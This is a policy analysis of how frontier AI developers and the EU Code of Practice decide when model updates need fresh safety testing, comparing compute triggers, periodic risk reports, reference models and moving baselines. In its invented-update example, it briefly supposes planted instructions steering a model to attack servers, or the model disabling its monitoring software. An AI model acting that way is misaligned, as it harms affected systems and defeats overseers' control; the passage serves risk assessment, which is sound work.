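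Anthropic acknowledged that it had no good measure of improvements made after pretraining, so it counted them in calendar time. But six months can contain one minor update or several major ones. If a new training method had made a model much better at biology two months after a full assessment, the calendar trigger would not have required another for four more months. The compute condition would have caught the change only if Anthropic had applied it to the finished model.

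### Claude Opus 4.1

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, 75 days after Claude Opus 4. The new model scored 74.5 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, up from 72.5 percent for Opus 4. In an addendum to the Opus 4 system card, Anthropic concluded that the update met neither condition for a full assessment, so its policy required no further testing.

Anthropic still ran automated tests related to biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI research. It also tested how the model handled harmful requests and whether it cheated on programming tasks. Anthropic kept its stronger ASL-3 safeguards in place. It had introduced them for Opus 4 because it could not rule out that Opus 4 would significantly help a novice obtain biological weapons.

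Those safeguards made the exemption easier to justify. Even if Opus 4.1 was somewhat better at helping novices, it already had the protections the policy required for that ability. The automated tests were mainly useful for checking that the model had not come close to the next thresholds, such as substantial help for a state weapons programme.

The coding result is consistent with a small update. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, and if 10 percent of the results differed between the two models, the standard error of the difference would be 1.4 points, so chance could explain much of the two-point gain. But the coding result provides little evidence about biology. Anthropic's extra tests were voluntary, so another company with the same rule could have released the same update without them.

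### Risk reports for all models together

By early 2026 Anthropic was finding it harder to show that its models were below the thresholds. In February it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but admitted that ruling out that ability required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised a separate sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

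Later that month, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) rewrote the whole policy and removed the fourfold trigger. Anthropic had revised the new version four times by July, and version 3.4 was still current when the company updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

Under version 3.4, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model publicly deployed as of a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that Anthropic believes pose significantly greater risks of high-stakes misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports. Anthropic estimates the risk that remains from each threat after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify the overall risk.

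Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of a newly released model if it determines that the model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. If it judges that an internal model's risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those already analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that judgement.

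The policy still uses effective compute in one place, to define a dramatic acceleration of AI research. In its example, normal progress is a ninefold rise in effective compute per year, and progress at double the rate is 81-fold. These rates show how the old fourfold trigger compares with the calendar:

| Progress per year | Time until a fourfold rise | Rise in six months | Rise in seven months |
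|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 7.6 months | 3-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 81-fold | 3.8 months | 9-fold | 13-fold |

A report every six months is at least as strict as the old compute trigger at the normal rate of progress, but if that rate doubled, models could improve ninefold between reports. A calendar therefore gives the least protection when progress is fastest, unless Anthropic recognises the acceleration and publishes the extra analyses.

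Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, with a coverage date of 15 July, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review by Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. Mowshowitz remarked that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed long. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, so the August report did not have to cover it, and the next report is not due until mid-February 2027. A model can therefore be in public use for almost seven months before a Risk Report has to include it.

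Version 3.0 had required each report to cover all models public on the day of publication. Anthropic introduced the coverage date so that its staff would not have to add very recent changes at short notice. It wanted the reports to be more thorough than system cards and to remain useful for several months.

The August report also shows why reviewing old models can be worthwhile. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic raised it because of new evidence about how models behaved, which a compute trigger would not have detected.

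The same report disclosed an unreleased model, called Model 2, that Anthropic's staff used heavily for coding and other work. Mowshowitz reports that it scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. A policy that covered only public releases would not have applied to Model 2. Which model is more capable can also depend on the test. Anthropic called Mythos 5 its most capable model when it came out, but the older Mythos Preview had scored higher on this test, at 54.8 percent.

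### The updates from Sonnet 5 to Mythos 5.2

Anthropic has analysed more releases than version 3.4 of its policy requires. When it released Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said the model did not advance the company's capability frontier, but it still tested the model in several areas the policy covers. It rated the risk of misalignment as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

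Anthropic assessed Opus 5 partly by comparing it with Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk it had rated very low. It found Opus 5 no more capable overall and saw no new worrying alignment properties. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, it rated the risk as low and referred to the August report for its reasoning. Each system card covered what had changed and relied on the periodic report for the general argument.

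Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, followed this pattern. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), its system card presented the update on alignment risk as a "delta", or change from the earlier analysis. Anthropic kept the rating at low and concluded that the model had not reached the company's threshold for helping to create novel biological or chemical weapons.

As part of the evidence on biology, teams of specialists worked with the model for up to 16 hours. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' results without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for results obtained with Opus 5.5. But no report so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still judged poorly which ideas were new and which details mattered.

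Mowshowitz agreed that the model was probably below the threshold, but complained that nobody outside Anthropic knew what result would have put it above. An indicative threshold would have addressed this complaint. If Anthropic had announced beforehand that 20 days and a feasibility score of 5 would count as a warning, for example, readers could have seen how much room was left. Without such figures, Anthropic can describe each result as a modest improvement on the last. Mowshowitz compared the process to boiling a frog, and doubted that it would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

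Mowshowitz disagreed with Anthropic about automated research. A few days earlier, METR, an independent evaluation group, had estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Doubling the rate of progress with AI is one way to reach Anthropic's threshold, so 1.9 looks very close.

But the two figures may measure different things. Anthropic had clarified in July that the threshold concerns the overall rate of progress compared with the past. If progress without AI tools would have slowed to half its old rate, a 1.9-fold acceleration would restore it to only 95 percent of the old rate, and the threshold would not be met. Anthropic argues that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress gives less cause to expect this. The clarification is defensible, but outsiders will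 find it harder to trust because Anthropic made it while its models were approaching the threshold.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, aimed to test models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. At Anthropic's example rate of ninefold progress a year, a sixfold rise would take almost ten months, so the three-month interval would usually have come first. Google presented both numbers as aims, which made them weaker than Anthropic's requirements.

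The February 2025 version contained neither number. Google DeepMind instead intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any model that might show an exceptional increase in capability. It kept the idea of a safety margin through "early warning evaluations", each with an alert threshold set below the danger level. A model that reaches the alert threshold might reach the danger level before the next round of tests.

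An alert threshold has to allow for the progress a developer expects between tests. If the danger level corresponds to a score of T, scores rise by g points a month, and the next tests are m months away, the alert threshold should be no higher than

A = T − g × m

Suppose the danger level T is 80 percent, the expected progress g is 3 points a month and the interval between tests m is 3 months. The alert threshold is then 71 percent. If progress speeds up to 5 points a month, a model that scored 70 percent, too low to raise an alert, would reach the danger level after two months, a month before the next tests. With six months between tests, the threshold would have to be 62 percent even at 3 points a month. A developer that promises only to test "regularly" gives outsiders no value for m, so they cannot judge whether the margin is large enough.

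In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the danger level, and Google DeepMind responded by speeding up its work on safeguards. This early response is an advantage over a rule with a single threshold, which may treat a model just below the line the same as one far below it. But like OpenAI's automated tests, an alert becomes less useful once every new model sets it off.

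Google DeepMind has also used results from one Gemini model to assess another, which avoids repeating every test for each model in a family. As with GPT-4.1, a reassuring result applies to the new model only if the tested model is stronger in every dangerous subject and the new model has no new tools.

A worrying result carries over to an update if the update is at least as capable as the earlier model. Mythos 5 had reached Anthropic's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the later system card, argued that Mythos 5.1 must automatically count as having reached it too. The review assumed that the update was at least as capable in dangerous subjects, though some of the biology reviewers disagreed. If that assumption were wrong, Anthropic would apply some unnecessary safeguards. Wrongly carrying over a reassuring result could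 leave a dangerous model with too few safeguards, so a developer should demand stronger evidence before carrying one over.

A new model can be better in one subject even when its general scores are similar to the old model's, so a developer could first run a few automated tests in each dangerous subject on both models. That would cost far less than repeating the expert work.

### Discretion and drift

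Version 3.4 does not define "significantly more capable" or attach a number to it, and Anthropic determines whether a model qualifies. The old wording, "notably more capable", was just as vague, but it came with the fourfold limit. Measuring a model against that limit was hard, but outsiders could at least have asked Anthropic for its estimate.

The reference model has also changed. Under version 2.2 of the policy, only a full assessment reset the baseline. Anthropic now compares a new model with every model whose relevant risks it has publicly analysed, even if only in a system card. Once it has analysed version 5.1 of a model in a system card, for example, the policy requires another analysis for version 5.2 only if that version is significantly more capable than 5.1. This is closer to a moving baseline, so a series of modest updates might never require a new analysis. The Risk Reports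 limit the problem because they cover the total remaining risk, but they appear only every three to six months, much like the six-month updates in the EU's code of practice.

Few people outside the company have any influence on these judgements. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the board's members, must also approve it if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as risky. External review is compulsory only if a report both covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and leaves out important information, though the Trust can request a review at any time. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.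 The firm could confirm that a report came out on time without considering whether a model released between reports needed its own analysis.

Anthropic says it moved away from fixed rules because it found that tests specified in advance could miss new risks or give warnings too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It also concluded that nobody could yet calculate the right buffer size. These are good reasons to let evaluators change their methods, but they don't explain why Anthropic could not keep a rough numerical trigger alongside its judgement. Even a poor measure of effective compute would occasionally force an assessment that the company had not expected to need.

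Anthropic also argued that if one careful developer stopped to meet strict requirements while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. This argument concerns when to halt development and is much weaker against testing. A full assessment every six months takes money and staff time, but it need not stop a company from training its next model.

Version 3.1 made clear that Anthropic could still pause when the policy did not require it. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety measures could catch up. While the pause lasts, there should be fewer new public models to analyse, so the rule for internal models matters more. That rule's 30-day limit starts when Anthropic determines that a model poses significantly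 greater risks, not when employees begin to use it, so a slow determination also delays the analysis.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for stricter laws requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, and for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic had already begun working with such evaluators. They could see the test results for each internal version and object if the company treated a large change as a small one.

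## The European rule for a model that is similarly safe to an earlier one

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is more specific than Anthropic's policy about when a developer may do less testing. If a new model is no more dangerous than a suitable earlier one, the developer can skip outside evaluation and some of the reporting. This exemption works well for smaller, cheaper versions of a fully assessed model, but less well for upgrades, because most are meant to be more capable.

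Signing the Code is voluntary, but it helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, but must still comply with the Act.

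### When an update is still the same model

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run and includes everything its developer does to it afterwards. Successive versions that share a pretraining run therefore count as one model, however much their abilities differ. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

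The rule is different when another company modifies the model. According to *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, a company that uses more than a third of the original training compute to modify the model becomes the provider of a new model, with duties limited to its modification. The original developer could use ten times that amount on further training without creating a new model, though it would still have duties for every version. An update's legal treatment therefore depends mostly on whether the change is "material", a term for which the Code sets no numerical threshold.

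### Lighter tests and the full process

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, describes two levels of testing. Developers run the lighter tests, which can be automated, throughout a model's life, at triggers they choose and justify in their safety frameworks. A trigger can be elapsed time, added training compute, a stage of development, wider access, more computing time per answer, or new tools. These tests need not meet the Code's standards for elicitation and scientific rigour.

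METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, suggests running lighter tests at every doubling of effective compute, after each phase of post-training, and before the model gets new tools. Anthropic once set a higher threshold, a fourfold rise in effective compute, but reaching it required a full assessment.

The Code's upper level is a full four-step process in which the developer identifies the risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable and, if not, adds safeguards and starts again. The developer must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and large-scale manipulation of people. Testers must elicit the model's capabilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could, and must also look for unexpected behaviour.

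Testers also need enough time to design or adapt their tests, fix errors in them, run them and analyse the results. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods, as an example rather than a fixed minimum. That is four weeks, longer than the gap between many releases in autumn 2026. SecureBio had only 15 weekdays for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may have been enough if most of its tests were ready beforehand.

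A developer must complete the full process before it first places a model on the EU market. Under Measure 7.6, it must repeat the process when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case that the risks are acceptable. Further post-training, new tools or more computing time per answer can do this if they materially change the model's abilities or tendencies. A serious incident can also do this, as can a better test that casts doubt on old results. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must finish the process before releasing the change. It can reuse any parts of the earlier assessment that still apply.

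Developers must also send the Commission's AI Office an updated safety report on their most capable models at least every six months, based on the full process. This catches changes that nobody considered material at the time. But a developer can skip the update if it will release a more capable model within a month, an exception several companies could have claimed at almost any time in the autumn of 2026. If the next model comes from a new pretraining run, skipping the update matters little, because that model needs the full process anyway. If it is another version of the same model, the developer might argue that the exception still applies and that the new version's changes are not material, and so avoid both the update and the full process. The better reading is probably that a new version of the same model doesn't count as "a more capable model" here, but the Code is not clear.

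### The safe reference model

Appendix 2 of the Code contains the exemption. The developer needs a "safe reference model", which must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code's publication, or it has completed the full process with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its safety report.
- The developer knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models. For another company's model, the developer needs all the information that a full process would require, including the weights.
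- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

### Three tests for the new model

The new model must then pass three tests against the reference model. The developer applies them separately for each risk, so a model can be exempt for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks.

Under the first test, the developer must go through the risks again and foresee no materially different scenario in which the new model could cause the harm. An update can fail this test even if the model's scores don't change, for example if it gives the model access to equipment it could not control before.

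The second test compares scores on lightweight benchmarks. All the new model's scores must be equal to or lower than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error", so a lower score on one benchmark cannot offset a higher score on another. The developer cannot simply reuse results from its lighter tests, because these benchmarks must meet the higher standards of the full process. However, it may disregard minor increases in ability that do not materially increase the risk.

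The size of the margin strongly affects whether a new model passes. Suppose a developer runs ten independent benchmarks on an old and a new model that are equally capable. With no margin, the new model has about a 50 percent chance of scoring no higher than the old one on each benchmark, so it has a 0.1 percent chance (0.5¹⁰) of passing all ten. If the developer allows a rise of two standard errors on each benchmark, that chance is 79 percent.

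But that margin also allows models with real improvements to pass. With 200 questions per benchmark and 10 percent of answers flipping between versions, two standard errors is about 4.5 points. A model whose true score rose 4 points on one benchmark and stayed the same on the others would have a 47 percent chance of passing all ten. With 2,000 questions per benchmark, the margin shrinks to 1.4 points and the same model would almost never pass.

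The Code also requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error. This has the opposite effect, because a developer with noisy results should be slower to claim the exemption. Testing the model on more questions satisfies both requirements.

The third test covers everything else the developer knows. There must be no known difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased. This test is the most likely to catch a change like emergent misalignment, which capability benchmarks would miss, but a developer that evaluates its models less will know about fewer differences.

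### What the exemption removes

| Duty | Ordinary model | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation before release | Required unless the developer cannot find qualified evaluators | Not required |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Required | Not required |
| Updated report every six months | Required for the most capable models, with two exceptions | Not required if the model is exempt for every identified risk |
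| Public summary of the safety report | Required where necessary to assess or reduce the risks | Not required |
| Safety report to the AI Office | Required | Required, with reasons for claiming the exemption |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Required | Required |

The Code is less clear about how much internal testing a developer can drop. Appendix 2 refers to "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process, but the Code lists no internal tests that a developer can skip for an exempt model. METR's template uses a permissive interpretation, under which the developer may run lighter tests to confirm that the model has stayed within established bounds.

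*The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025) gives the example of a developer that trains large, medium and small models together, such as Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the developer can show that Opus is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it can concentrate its effort on Opus. Campos, who founded the risk-management organisation SaferAI, sees this as the purpose of the clause. This uses scarce experts well, since a weaker model seldom adds a danger that the stronger one lacks. The requirement that every score be no higher also settles the question OpenAI left open with GPT-4.1 of whether some earlier model had been stronger in all the dangerous areas.

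### An invented update

Suppose a developer completed the full process for version A in September and wants to release version B in November. B has had further post-training to make it better at office work. Unlike A, it can also log in to a company's servers and work there unsupervised. Both versions come from the same pretraining run, but under this rule the Code's comparison is between individual versions, so A can serve as the reference model.

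Because B has access to the servers, someone could plant hidden instructions on one and get B to attack the others, or B could disable the software that monitors it. These scenarios are new, so B fails the first test for cyberattacks and loss of control, whatever its scores. The new access is also probably a material change under Measure 7.6, so the developer must finish the full process for those two risks before release.

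The developer foresees no new scenario for biological weapons. B scores 56 percent on a 1,000-question biology benchmark, compared with 55 percent for A. If 10 percent of answers changed between right and wrong, the standard error of the difference is one point, so the rise could easily be due to chance. For the third test, the developer finds that the new training data contained spreadsheets and emails but no laboratory work. It can reasonably claim the exemption for biology. If the data had included thousands of laboratory protocols, the same one-point rise would warrant further investigation.

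B scores slightly lower than A on manipulation and nothing else relevant has changed, so the developer claims the exemption for that risk too. Because B is not exempt for every risk, the developer must still arrange outside evaluation for cyberattacks and loss of control and submit the six-monthly report.

### Why exempt updates cannot form a chain

In January the developer makes version C, which scores 58 percent in biology, two points above B and three above A. The developer has to use the three-point difference, because B skipped part of the full process for biology and so cannot be the reference model for that risk.

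Two provisions of the Code imply that an exempt model cannot serve as the reference model for a later one, although the Code does not say so outright. A reference model released after the Code's publication must have completed the full process. If an exempt model loses its status, the developer must complete the parts it previously skipped, which implies that an exempt model has not completed that process. A series of small increases must therefore be measured from the same fixed baseline, rather than each from the exempt model before it. Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's current policy prevents the baseline from moving as clearly.

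One gap in this protection is that models on the market before 10 July 2025 can serve as reference models without ever having completed the Code's process. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, could qualify if nothing else suggested that its risks were unacceptable. This gap matters less each year because the new model must score no higher than the old one, and few leading models of late 2026 would meet that condition. But the gap could still help a developer release a cheap model about as capable as those of early 2025.

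The allowance for minor increases is a more lasting problem. The Code sets no numerical threshold for "minor", so a fixed baseline limits the total increase only if the developer eventually decides that it is no longer minor. A developer could set its own threshold in its safety framework, for example by ending the exemption when a model scores more than two points above the reference model on any benchmark.

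An old reference model can also turn out to be unsafe. The developer then has up to six months to find another reference model or complete the full process for every model that relied on the old one. If models B and C both relied on model A, new evidence that A is unsafe would cast doubt on all three. The developer must still restrict or withdraw a model if it concludes that the risk is unacceptable, but it may be slow to conclude this about models it has tested only lightly.

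The developer makes the first judgement about whether its model is similarly safe to an earlier one. It sends its reasons to the AI Office by the time of release, or up to 15 business days later if it supplies an interim report and the Office believes it is acting in good faith. The Code does not require the Office to approve the claim first. CSET points out that developers also decide what level of risk is acceptable, although they must do so in advance, which makes it harder to change that level just before a launch.

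### Signatories' use of the rule and its enforcement

The public is unlikely to see how signatories use the exemption. Signatories send their reasons to the AI Office in confidence and need not publish a summary for an exempt model, so a company that never mentions the rule may have used it often or not at all. Anthropic described Mythos 5.2's alignment risk as a change from an earlier analysis, which resembles the European approach but does not show that Anthropic claimed the exemption. CSET criticised the Code's limited disclosure in general, and the problem is worst for exempt models because they get the least outside testing and the least disclosure.

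The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for new models in August 2026 and will gain it for existing models in August 2027, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), a notice from Portugal's trade agency, AICEP. The Commission counts later versions as the same model, so an update to a model from before August 2025 may also fall under the later date. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that an amendment to the Act, which took effect in July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk AI systems. Those obligations are separate from the ones for general-purpose models.

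Campos expected the AI Office to enforce the rules gradually, starting with some areas and using fines only after other steps had failed. Much of this would happen in private correspondence, so after four months of enforcement powers, outsiders have little basis for judging whether the exemption works. A public decision on how large a "minor" increase can be would be especially useful, because every signatory could apply it to its next update.

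### State laws on modified models

California's SB 53 has a simpler test. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. Each large developer must explain in its published safety policy how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to need a report. The law does not define a substantial modification or require a comparison with a reference model. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows California's approach closely, and Illinois has passed a similar law.

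In California, a developer whose policy counted only new pretraining as a substantial modification might publish nothing about Version B, even though B can now work unsupervised on a company's servers. But anyone could read the policy's definition and object to it. In Europe, the same developer would have to assess the new server access before release and justify the biology exemption to the AI Office, but the public might never see its reasons.

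## How small updates added up in OpenAI's models, 2025 to 2026

The European rule compares exempt updates with a fully assessed model, so that small increases cannot add up unnoticed. OpenAI's system cards document one real series of updates. In April 2025, OpenAI rated its o3 model below the High threshold for cybersecurity. In August 2026, after releases with version numbers such as 5.2 and 5.4, it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI recognised this before releasing Astra, but only after it had begun working with the model internally.

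### Seven updates of 2.9 points

Suppose the last fully assessed model scores 40 on a test of a dangerous capability, and danger begins at 60. The developer releases an update every three weeks and examines it only if it raises the score by more than 3 points, but each update raises it by 2.9.

| Update | Week | Score | Gain over previous version | Gain over last fully assessed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
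| 1 | 3 | 42.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 6 | 45.8 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 9 | 48.7 | 2.9 | 8.7 |
| 5 | 15 | 54.5 | 2.9 | 14.5 |
| 7 | 21 | 60.3 | 2.9 | 20.3 |

With a moving baseline, the model passes the danger level at the seventh update without anyone having examined any of the updates. With a fixed baseline, the second update triggers an examination. A full assessment every six months would come too late, because the model becomes dangerous after 21 weeks and the assessment is due after 26.

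Compute triggers have the same problem, and it grows faster because the increases multiply. Suppose a fourfold rise in effective compute requires a full assessment, as it once did at Anthropic, and each update multiplies effective compute by 1.8. Measured from a fixed baseline, compute has grown 3.2-fold after two updates and 5.8-fold after three, so the third update triggers an assessment. If the baseline moves with each update, the measured increase is always 1.8-fold, and no assessment is triggered even after five updates have multiplied effective compute by 19.

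Scores also vary by chance, which can help a moving baseline catch slow growth. Suppose eight updates each add 2.5 points, taking the model from 40 to 60 in 24 weeks. If 10 percent of answers flip between versions and the developer uses 1,000 questions, chance will push at least one of the eight measured gains above 3 points about 95 percent of the time. With 10,000 questions, this happens only about 38 percent of the time, so a more accurate test can make a moving baseline worse at catching slow growth. With a fixed baseline, even the 1,000-question test would flag the second update about 98 percent of the time.

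According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company decided in advance to investigate further if GPT-5.5's biochemistry score rose 30 points over that of its predecessor, GPT-5.4 Thinking. The score rose from 31.0 to 32.3 percent, which was too little to trigger an investigation. If OpenAI kept applying this rule to each new model and its predecessor, the score could climb from 31 to 100 percent in three updates of 23 points without triggering one. OpenAI ran many other biology tests, so it would probably notice such a rise another way.

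### The releases from o3 to Astra

In cybersecurity, OpenAI rates a model High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It rates a model Critical if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many strongly defended critical systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on strongly defended targets when given only a general goal.

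Two of OpenAI's automated tests appear repeatedly in the table. One is a set of professional-level "capture the flag" (CTF) exercises, and the other is the Cyber Range, in which a model must carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. A model passes a Cyber Range scenario if it succeeds at least once in several attempts. The table leaves out some smaller releases, such as GPT-5.1.

| Model and date | Compared mainly with | OpenAI's automated scores | Cybersecurity rating | Testing beyond the automated suite |
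|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | o1, o3-mini | CTF 59%; range 0 of 2 | Below High | Pattern Labs, UK and US government institutes |
| GPT-5 Thinking, August 2025 | o3 | CTF similar to o3; range 0 of 5 | Below High | Pattern Labs |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, December 2025 | Earlier GPT-5 models | Range at least 7 of 15 | Below High | Irregular |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.2 | Range 12 of 15 | High | Apollo Research, for sabotage |
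| GPT-5.4 Thinking, March 2026 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Range 11 of 15 | High | Irregular, Apollo Research |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | Range 14 of 15 | High | Irregular, US government, long attacks on real software |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 96.7% on a new CTF set | High | Irregular, UK government, long attacks on real software |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% on ExploitBench | Critical | Irregular, expert-led attacks on real software |

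OpenAI found GPT-5 about level with o3 on both of its cybersecurity tests, but outside testing suggested a gain. The security firm Pattern Labs found that average success in simulated network attacks had risen from 29 percent for o3 to 49 percent for GPT-5, though it had changed its set of challenges slightly. Neither model solved any of the four hardest challenges, so the firm still expected GPT-5 to be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

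The next change was much larger. OpenAI expanded the range to 15 scenarios, including the five that GPT-5 had failed. GPT-5.2 Thinking, covered by OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), came out four months after GPT-5 and passed all five. OpenAI still rated it below High. OpenAI also rated GPT-5.2-Codex, a version for programming, below High, while describing it as "very capable" in cybersecurity.

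The first High rating came on 5 February 2026, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the rating was a precaution, as OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. A month later, OpenAI gave GPT-5.4 Thinking the same rating because the model met all of the company's warning thresholds, which meant OpenAI could not rule out High capability.

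OpenAI continued to treat GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and an August update to GPT-5.6 as High. The models improved considerably between February and August, but the ratings did not reflect this.

### How the reference model changed the result

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) uses GPT-5.2 Thinking as its main baseline because there was no GPT-5.3 Thinking. The new model's range score was 73 percent, up from 47 percent for GPT-5.2 Thinking but down from 80 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex, which was only a month old. OpenAI reported both comparisons and based the High rating on the model's similarity to GPT-5.3-Codex. Reporting only one comparison could have made the same model look like a large advance or a slight decline.

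The 47 percent is a lower bound. GPT-5.2 Thinking never ran four of the 15 scenarios, and OpenAI counted them as failures because other testing suggested it would probably not pass them. If it had passed all four, it would have scored 73 percent, the same as GPT-5.4. But GPT-5.4 still did better on the 11 scenarios that both models ran, passing ten while GPT-5.2 passed seven.

The range is also too coarse for a small trigger, because each scenario is worth 6.7 points and the score cannot rise by only 3. A pass takes one success in 16 attempts, so a model with a 5 percent chance of success per attempt passes a scenario 56 percent of the time, and a model with a 20 percent chance passes 97 percent of the time. The score therefore rises quickly when a model starts to succeed occasionally, then hardly moves as it becomes reliable. Chance can also let an older model pass a scenario that newer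 ones fail, as when GPT-5.2-Codex passed Leaked Token and both GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 failed it.

### Where the scores stop being comparable

No test in the table gives comparable scores for every model from o3 to Astra. OpenAI tested o3 on two range scenarios, GPT-5 on five and GPT-5.2 on most of the 15. With GPT-5, OpenAI also increased the number of attempts at the easier scenarios from 16 to 30. ChatGPT agent, an earlier system, had failed one of these scenarios in all 16 attempts. When given 30 attempts, it succeeded once, which raised its score. OpenAI attributed the difference to the extra attempts. A system with a true success rate of one in 30 would fail all 16 attempts about 58 percent of the time.

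Elicitation effort also changed. Pattern Labs allowed 50 turns per challenge when it tested GPT-5. By March 2026 the firm, now called Irregular, allowed GPT-5.4 up to 1,000. Some of the apparent progress between the two models may come from the extra turns.

By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had saturated the old CTF exercises and failed only one range scenario. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) replaced the exercises with 63 harder ones, chosen because GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved them, and no longer listed the range among its cybersecurity tests. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7 percent on the new set. This suggests a large improvement since February, but choosing questions that an earlier model did badly on tends to exaggerate the difference. Two months later, OpenAI retired the new set too.

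A model's reported score on the same benchmark can change from one card to the next. On FrontierCyber, Irregular's test of finding and exploiting unknown flaws, Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges (10 percent) in the July card and 34 of 226 (15 percent) in the September card. Astra solved 86 of 226 (38 percent) in the September card. Comparing that result with Sol's July score would overstate the gain by about five percentage points.

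Between April and July, OpenAI changed two indicative thresholds in biology after consulting 20 outside experts. It lowered the threshold on a protein-binding test from 50 to 30 percent and raised the one on a DNA-design test from 80 to 90 percent. Sol scored 7.6 percent on the first test and 13.7 percent on the second, so neither change affected its rating. But if a developer can move a threshold between updates, readers need to see how the new model would have done against the old threshold.

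OpenAI had good reason to replace tests that nearly every new model passed. It also ran Sol on the new tests it used for Astra, so the two can be compared directly. But this approach still mainly compares each model with the one before it. To measure the total change, OpenAI could run an older reference model, such as GPT-5.3-Codex, on each new test. This would cost much less than repeating the expert work.

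### A second series from an outside tester

Irregular's CyScenarioBench, a test of long attacks that require planning, provides a more consistent record. Each model's score comes from its own system card, except GPT-5.2's, which comes from the GPT-5.4 card.

| Model | Scenarios solved at least once | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 1 | – |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5 of 11 | 11% |
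| GPT-5.5 | 7 of 11 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of 11 | 28% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 of 10 | 59% |

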